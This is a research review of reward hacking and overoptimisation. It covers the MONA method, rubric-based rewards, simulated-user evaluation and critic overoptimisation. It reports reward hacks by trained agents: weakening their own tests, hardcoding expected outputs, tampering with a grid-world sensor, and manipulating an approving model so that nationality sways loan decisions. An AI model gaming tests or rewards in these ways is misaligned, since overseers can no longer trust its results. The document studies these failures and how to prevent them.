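A chatbot can earn a high rating with a single reply by flattering its user. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) are more worried about reward hacks that take several steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, an agent might first weaken the test that its later work has to pass. Such hacks are hard to detect because each step can look harmless, and early steps can lead to situations that people have no experience in judging. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice the bad behaviour, so they can miss hacks that are this hard to detect.

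Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), instead removes the incentive for multi-step hacks. It does so by changing what the agent maximises. Let $r_j$ be the reward at step $j$, $T$ the last step, and $\gamma$ a factor of at most 1 that can give later rewards less weight. At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big],$$

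while MONA trains it to maximise

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A_i$, the approval, is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. Both agents can learn long-term plans. In ordinary training, the algorithm passes credit for a late reward back to the earlier steps that made it possible, whether or not anyone understands how. With MONA, a step gets credit for its later usefulness only if the overseer expected it to be useful.

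In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the overseer can make the forecast by reading the agent's explanation of the step, running a prediction market or spending thousands of hours on research. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step.

Farquhar and colleagues prove which states and rewards an agent has an incentive to control, meaning that controlling them could increase the quantity it maximises. When an ordinary agent takes action $a_i$, it has an incentive to control the states $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and the rewards $r_i, \dots, r_T$. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only $s_i$, the state that the action directly affects, and the rewards $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. The proof uses the fact that an incentive exists only if a causal chain runs from the action, through the state, to a reward that counts. Under MONA, later rewards don't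 count towards the current action. The agent does still have an incentive to control the approval $r^A_i$, for instance by making a useless step look useful.

An agent trained with MONA can become more skilled than its overseer. Suppose the overseer's approval of a step is an accurate forecast of the reward an expert would collect by taking over after it. The agent then picks the step that would be best if the expert continued from there. The expert's own choice is always one of the options, so the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert would. If the forecasts describe a perfect expert, the agent learns the best possible plan.

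### An agent that writes its own tests

In the main experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based mainly on the share of its own tests that the program passed. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The experiment imitates work that people can evaluate only with the AI's help.

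Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with ten to twenty tests that the agent never saw, which showed whether its programs really worked. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was "a bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They trained ten agents with each method, using the same scores. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the step of writing the tests.

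After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had produced better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem that involved capitalising the first and last letter of every word, an ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while a MONA agent also tested sentences and single letters.

By about 500 steps, the ordinary agents were hacking the reward heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times on an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also made the program eight characters shorter, which gained 0.016 points under a small penalty for length. The ordinary agents later settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

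The ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on the hidden tests. The MONA agents improved throughout. An example with invented scores shows why the two methods led to different tests. Thorough tests occasionally contain a mistake and are harder for the program to pass. The experiment gave the score for tests a weight of 0.1.

| | Thorough tests | One easy test, ten times |
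|---|---|---|
| Weighted score for the tests | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Score for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training strongly favours the easy test. MONA removes most of that advantage but doesn't reverse it, because the score ignores coverage. The MONA agents probably wrote varied tests because Gemini already tends to, and the training did little to discourage this. An overseer who also forecast how well the tests would catch errors would give the agent an incentive to write thorough ones.

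### Noisy forecasts and leaked outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern in two other environments. A language model that assessed loan applications was supposed to ignore nationality. It did so after training with MONA but not after ordinary training. In a toy grid world, an agent learned to tamper with a sensor and collect a reward twice under ordinary training, but learned to do the task as intended under MONA.

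The grid world is simple enough for the researchers to calculate perfect forecasts, so they could add random errors and measure the effect. The short-sighted agent failed at the task more often when the errors were larger. Letting it optimise over several steps restored good performance without hacking, even with large errors, but optimising too far ahead brought the hacking back. Developers of a real system wouldn't know in advance how many steps ahead they could let an agent optimise before it started hacking.

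These errors were random, but people's errors about plans can follow a pattern. Participants in Balepur and colleagues' study seemed to favour plans that sounded familiar or specific. An agent trained on their forecasts would learn to make every plan sound that way.

Hacking can also return if the approval contains information about outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The training was still short-sighted, but the agent learned to earn approval by influencing the frozen copy's decision. Nationality then affected the loan decisions again.

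They rank six ways of forming the approval, from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this step | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The agent learns only plans that the overseer can follow |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
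| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may lead the overseer to complete a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | This is ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases. A critic trained on records of people following plans would be more like the prediction market. The better such a critic predicts outcomes, the more closely training on its scores resembles training on the outcomes. Developers who want to replace execution feedback would welcome that accuracy, but Farquhar and colleagues also see it as a reason for caution, because the critic may correctly predict that a plan will succeed by means the overseer would reject.

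RLHS reaches the opposite conclusion about foresight, but it addresses a different problem. Farquhar and colleagues classify flattery as a single-step hack, and they would rather tackle it by helping overseers make better judgements than by showing them outcomes.

### What the method gives up

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have produced it. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, so there is little reason to distrust the outcome. MONA is more attractive when the measure of success is unreliable.

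MONA still allows hacks within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, until the penalty for length outweighed the reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that people can judge a single action more reliably than a long sequence, and that a hack within one action usually does less harm. Both claims depend on keeping the steps small. If a model writes a whole plan in one reply and a person then follows it, the plan is a single step, and MONA does not stop the model from writing plans that only look good.

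Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Each step in a series could look good to the overseer, yet the series could still end in reward hacking. An agent might also reason about its own future and choose a step that commits it to a goal of its own. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah attribute this concern largely to the researcher Richard Ngo. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

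A practical version would need a learned critic instead of exact forecasts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the grid world. Two simple statistical models estimated the probability that the agent would behave as intended and the probability that it would hack, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The first two rows of the table come from data released with the original experiment.

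| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and acknowledges that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. One of the two statistical models also learned from examples labelled as hacks, which overseers wouldn't have if they couldn't detect hacks. Still, the result suggests that a poor critic can make an agent useless without making it dangerous.

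### Plans that nobody can try

In medicine, testing a bad plan can harm patients, and in most other sciences a single test takes too long to serve as a training signal. But experienced researchers often find faults in a plan before anyone starts work on it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward from this kind of criticism.

A language model read published papers and extracted research goals, each with a rubric listing the requirements a good plan should meet. A second language model cut each rubric to ten requirements and kept the best goal from each paper. Machine-learning papers supplied 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing. One test goal is to build a system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools more reliably. Its rubric requires the system to run without human help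 and to detect when further changes wouldn't help.

The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees the goal but not the rubric. A frozen copy of the same model grades each plan with the help of the rubric and a sample solution. Checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one, so the copy can provide a useful signal even though it is no more capable than the writer. The grading has three stages:

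1. The grader lists the plan's weaknesses.
2. For each requirement, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, for example that the plan should be specific, well justified and cost-efficient. A requirement counts as met only if the grader finds no violation.
3. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required formatting.

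A plan that meets six of the ten requirements therefore gets a reward of 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight plans for the same goal. The reward satisfies Farquhar and colleagues' condition for approval, because it doesn't depend on what happens when somebody follows the plan.

In trials with a smaller model, training on these rewards raised the share of requirements met from 12.0% to 29.7%, as judged by Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Without either the specific rubrics or the general guidelines, the share reached about 20%. Training the model to imitate the sample solutions lowered the share to 3.4%, because the model picked up their style but failed to follow even explicit instructions.

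In the main test, three leading models of the time graded plans in machine learning, medicine and other quantitative fields. The relative gains over the original Qwen3-30B were 12% to 22% in the paper's summary, but 10% to 15% in its detailed results. With a 20% relative gain, a plan that met five requirements would meet six. The training also carried over between fields, as a model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals.

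Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with the original model's. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, spending 45 minutes on each comparison.

| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
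| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also judged 84% of the rubric requirements necessary for a good plan.

### Better scores and better research

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of these plans. The 73.4% figure for research outcomes is therefore a forecast, and experts did poorly at such forecasts in the studies by Si and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues.

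A rubric also reflects how one team solved the problem. The rubric for the documentation task requires a trial-and-error method modelled on how people learn to use tools. The goal doesn't include this requirement, so a plan that worked equally well by another method could lose a point. Hao and colleagues' verifier, which learned to reward resemblance to a reference plan, has a similar weakness. All the rubrics come from written-up research, so they probably contain little about projects that failed and were abandoned, but the robot experiments suggest that a critic needs to learn from failures.

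The experts' answers on clarity and feasibility should concern anyone who wants plans that people can follow. During training, the grader's scores for cost and effort efficiency rose while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell, so the grader was rewarding plans that were becoming needlessly complicated. Goel and colleagues used the version of the model from step 100, before the grader's overall score began to diverge from Claude's, a sign of overoptimisation.

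For medicine and the other fields, the only evidence is grades from language models. On the machine-learning plans, the three models' majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two possible verdicts were equally common, the models and experts would agree on about 65% of comparisons. This is enough to detect an average difference over many plans, but any individual grade is unreliable.

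Goel and colleagues reply that their plans are drafts for scientists, who can remove unnecessary steps before starting work. Experts' opinions may be good enough for judging whether a draft is useful, and in medicine there may be no better signal to train on. In machine learning, researchers could test the plans by carrying out both models' versions without knowing which model wrote each one. Si and colleagues' researchers needed 103 hours per idea. At that rate, carrying out two plans for each of the 100 goals would take about 20,600 hours, compared with 225 hours for the experts' comparisons.

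## Whether simulated users can stand in for people

If a language model could simulate the person who follows a plan, getting execution feedback would take only computing time. Developers already use simulated users to test AI agents, and increasingly to train them. Several studies published in 2026 compared the results of giving people and simulated users the same tasks.

### How a simulated-user test works

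*τ-bench* (2024) tests AI agents as customer-service representatives for an online shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, give the customer's identity and goal, such as returning an air purifier. The two models exchange messages. The agent can also look up and change records in a database, but the customer sees only the agent's messages.

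When the conversation ends, a program calculates the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct result, and the second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything the task required. Each is otherwise 0, so one wrong refund fails the task. The customer mainly supplies information and approves actions, which should be easier to simulate than someone carrying out a whole plan.

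### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to replace the simulated customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or write like people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think that these models had trouble following complicated instructions, so the agent's lower success rates with them aren't evidence that they are realistic.

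The simulated customers made the agent's job easier in several ways. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o.

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the person gave a name and postcode only when asked, had to identify themselves again after an authentication error, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o supplied the details in full sentences and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent found the wrong booking, and the person twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised for the confusion and moved on to a request for extra bags. In a comparison on 50 tasks, people directly asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages, and GPT-5-mini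 never did.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had rated. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's. Its ratings were also higher for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower for whether the task was completed.

People disagreed with the automatic check too. They rated 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both people and the check can be wrong, since a customer who can't see the database may not notice a wrong refund, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks and their checks. Developers still have to choose which kind of success a simulated user should predict.

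Telling the simulated user to behave more realistically didn't solve the problem. On the 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the agent's success rates also moved further from those with people.

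### Different simulators and different people

The choice of simulator can change an agent's measured success rate by almost nine percentage points. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the exact difference is uncertain. But a company that changed its simulator between two tests could easily mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in its agent.

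Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. If $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of people's attempts at that level, the calibration gap is

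$$\sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|.$$

For participants in the United States, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. The average success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent never completed the hardest tasks with simulated users but completed them in 30.8% of attempts with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

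Part of this gap comes from the method. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time will still produce five failures in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks would have looked easier in new runs with the same simulator. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, though it rests on only three tasks. On a similar measure, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found a gap of 8.1 points between groups of people doing the same tasks, compared with 9.6 points between people and users simulated by GPT-4o, and 17.2 with GPT-5.1. The best simulators were therefore almost as close to people as one small group of people was to another, at least in success rates by difficulty.

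The simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration gap was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success rates remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

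Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. When the customer was simulated, the customer was mainly responsible for 40.0% of the failures and the agent for 48.9%. When the customer was a person, those figures were 62.2% and 24.5%. Balepur and colleagues had likewise attributed most failed attempts to carry out a plan to the executor. Simulated users apparently make too few of the mistakes that a helpful plan should prevent.

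### Medical advice from a chatbot

Simulated users also failed to predict how much trouble people would have with medical advice from language models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of patients with common conditions. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever source they normally would at home. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

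Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In another test, they had a language model play a patient who consulted those models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used their own sources, mostly search engines and health websites, chose the right action about as often as people who used a language model, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

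Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but people often left it out of their answers. People were poor at picking out the relevant conditions, which made up 34.0% of those the models suggested and only 38.7% of those in people's final answers.

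The simulated patients reproduced some of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing an action. Bean and colleagues then tested whether people did better in the scenarios where the simulated patients did better. They found no relationship for naming conditions. For choosing an action, the slope of the fitted line was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+, and only the GPT-4o slope was clearly above zero.

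Bean and colleagues call these relationships weak, but the slopes are low partly because the simulated patients behaved so uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. A slope of 0.33 means that people succeeded about 33 percentage points more often in a scenario where the simulated patients always succeeded than in one where they always failed. The simulation may therefore have contained useful information about which scenarios were hard, but it contained very little about how often people would fail.

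The study took place in 2024, and much stronger models now exist, so a newer assistant might ask better questions and lose less information. Bean and colleagues also tested only one way of prompting a simulated patient, so their results don't rule out a better simulator.

### The case for simulation

Supporters of simulation can reply that a test doesn't need to get the average success rate right if it ranks the plans correctly. Unlike a person, a simulated user can also try every plan without remembering earlier attempts, so researchers wouldn't need the correction for differences in skill that Balepur and colleagues made.

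Repeatability depends on how much freedom the simulated user has. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *AppWorld-UL* that τ-bench's simulated customers have so much freedom that it is hard to tell whether the agent or the customer caused a failure. Their own simulated user has a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent asks about something else, the user deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide. This makes tests of agents more repeatable, but a user who always gives the correct answer from a list can't reproduce the misunderstandings that cause real people to fail.

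The evidence on rankings is moderately encouraging. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started with 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things like websites and games. They had six simulators play these users with nine agents. They then ranked the agents by how favourably the simulated users reacted, and compared this with a ranking based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

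Nine agents make 36 pairs. The simulator that ranked the agents best put 30 pairs in the right order (a tau of 0.67 and a pairwise accuracy of 83%). The simulator with the highest overall score, which also counted resemblance to real users, got 26 right (a tau of 0.44). Seeming human and ranking correctly are evidently different abilities. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, found a correlation of only 0.09 between how humanlike simulated search users seemed to a classifier and how well they ranked search systems.

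Candidates of similar quality are harder to rank. The simulator in *AutoSim* (2026) correctly ordered about 83% of the pairs among twelve search systems. Among the six systems closest in quality, it got 10 of 15 pairs right on data from 2023 and 14 of 15 on data from 2024. Two plans that the same language model writes for the same request will often be close in quality too.

Simulators fitted to records of real users seem more promising. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested their value for training by having copies of a small assistant learn from conversations with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages people had written to chatbots. In both cases, two other language models scored the conversations,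 and those scores were the reward.

Then 283 people worked on writing tasks and repeatedly chose between replies from two assistants. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, so the training made no detectable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing model. On a separate benchmark, larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, while larger role-playing models gave no significant improvement. As in Wang and colleagues' forecasts of experiments, records of what really happened helped more than a stronger model.

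This is the best evidence that simulated users can help in training, but it doesn't show that they can replace execution feedback. The simulators kept the conversation going and didn't determine the reward. The participants chose the replies they preferred, and Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether the assistant helped them write better texts. Assistants trained with the two simulators did about equally well on the benchmark's mathematics and coding questions, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

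*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulator from Meta, trained on human conversations and on users' own reports of what they were thinking. On τ-bench, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading general-purpose models played the customers. With simulators trained for that role, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the 63.6% that the paper reports for human customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study reports the same human figure, but with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap between simulated and human customers may come from the better agent.

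Another experiment compared agents trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user to agents trained with GPT-5.5 in that role. Both were tested with nine simulators that had not been used to train either, but not with people. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1.

### What training requires

A simulator used for training has to get the difference between two plans right. Its average success rate matters much less, because GRPO cancels out any error that affects all plans for a request equally.

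Suppose that people fail whenever a simulated user fails, and sometimes also make a decisive mistake that the simulated user wouldn't make. If the simulated user succeeds with plan $i$ at a rate $s_i$, and people make such a mistake in a share $m_i$ of the remaining attempts, people's success rate is

$$p_i = s_i(1 - m_i).$$

The next table applies this formula to two invented pairs of plans.

| Pair | Plan | Simulated success | Decisive mistakes by people | Success with people |
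|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 95% | 25% | 71% |
| 1 | B | 90% | 25% | 68% |
| 2 | C | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| 2 | D | 90% | 10% | 81% |

In both pairs, the simulator overstates the average success rate by about 23 percentage points. It ranks the plans in the first pair correctly but reverses the order in the second, so a model trained on its scores there would learn to write the worse plan. Comparing average success rates, such as 63.6% and 77.8% on τ-bench, can't show whether a simulator ranks plans correctly.

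To stand in for people, a simulated user has to make more mistakes with the plans that cause people to make more. A simulated user with perfect arithmetic, for example, would succeed with both plans for Balepur and colleagues' basketball question, including the one that led most people to a wrong answer. Both plans would then earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Adding random mistakes at the same rate for every plan would lower the average success rate to the human level but wouldn't change how the plans rank.

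The reward should also depend on what the simulated user achieved, because its approval can be misleading. In an example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only instructions for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Existing scores for simulators can miss this fault. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to approve broken work, the combined scores from three earlier evaluation methods went up.

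A direct test would give people and simulated users the same pairs of plans, and count how often the simulated users did better with the plan that worked better for people. The studies on τ-bench and the medical study compared tasks, simulators and groups of people, but not alternative plans for the same task. Balepur and colleagues' study came closest to this test with a GPT-4o agent, which had a pairwise accuracy of 60% and was not trained on records of people. A simulator fitted to people's attempts at following plans, including their mistakes, might do considerably better, but none of these studies built one.

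## Whether a critic stays accurate under training

A critic that ranks ordinary plans well may still be unsafe to train on, because training changes the plans it has to rank. The model learns to write whatever scores highly, including plans that the critic overrates. Past some point the score keeps rising while real success stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. For example, the shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings produced higher satisfaction but lower utility as training went on.

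### Why the top score contains the most error

In an invented example, the true values of plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The critic's score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. It would pick the better of two random plans 75% of the time, more often than any forecaster did in Balepur and colleagues' study. For each request, a developer generates several plans and keeps the highest-scoring one.

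| Plans per request | Score of the chosen plan | Error in that score | True value | True value if the critic has a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | −1.00 |

A plan can reach the top by being good or by being lucky, and the winner of a large contest is usually both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. If true values $X$ and errors $Z$ both average zero, a plan with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true value of

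$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

Here the ratio is ½, so half of the winning score is error. The true value of the winning plan still rises with the number of plans compared, in line with the √R² rule for choosing among machine-learning ideas. With this kind of error, the winning plan falls short of its score, but comparing more plans never makes the result worse.

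The last column adds a different kind of error. One plan in 1,000 has a defect that the critic misses. Its true value is −1, but the critic gives it a score of 10, higher than any ordinary plan's. This hardly matters with 16 plans per request, but with 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one plan is defective and that a defective plan is chosen. A test on random pairs would almost never reveal the flaw, since only about two pairs in 1,000 contain such a plan. The robot world models that showed successful grasps after a miss made this kind of error.

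The form of the critic's error therefore matters more than its average size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, depending on the conditions.

### Measurements since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements. People's judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against the small ones, and checked the results with the large one. They measured how far the language model had moved from its original version by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two versions give every response the same probability. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true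 reward followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{or}\quad R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the first formula is for picking the best of $n$ responses and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ the damage from going too far. By the first formula, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is then $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the safe distance and the best achievable reward. They fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

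Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, a reward model may keep favouring length after it stops helping. Their experiments treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so they don't show what happens when people who rate plans beforehand are wrong about what will help them.

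Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

The newest measurements connect the safe distance to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

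$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given request. The best of $k$ random draws from a bell curve is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above average. A divergence of $K$ allows about as much selection as choosing among $e^K$ responses, but $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses. Whichever number is smaller sets the limit. Developers should therefore let the model drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the data.

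Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects critics, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the evaluators. The highest true reward grew almost exactly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons ($R^2$ = 0.992 for the smallest critic), although $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). If the gain were strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the gain by only 40%. The experiment makes the critics look better than they are, because the researchers used the true reward to decide where to stop.

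Sometimes there is no early gain to preserve. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the reward favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. It rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored responses, while the true reward stayed near zero.

### A good judge of plans it didn't help to write

Searching for a plan with a high score puts the same pressure on a critic as training does, and researchers can observe the effect one step at a time. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A world model predicts where a series of movements will take the robot, and a planner repeatedly adjusts the movements to bring the predicted end point closer to the goal. The researchers stopped the search at various stages, carried out the plans in the simulator and measured how far from the goal the robot actually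 ended up, using the world model's own representation of images.

The average real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments. It was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90, so the last 60 adjustments did not reduce it further. The predicted error fell throughout. The gap between the two, which the researchers call optimism, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

They then tested whether the world model could still rank plans. At each of 300 moments in the maze, they took eight plans from each of three sources and carried out all 24 from the same position. The sources were the search, a record of earlier movements from similar positions, and a network that had learned from such records to propose movements towards a given goal.

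| Source of the plans | Rank correlation, predicted and real error | Best of eight chosen (chance is 12.5%) | Real error of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The world model was the same in all three rows, but its rankings were useful only for plans that hadn't been optimised against it. Some of the drop could be because the search's plans were more similar in quality, but that can't explain the large increase in optimism.

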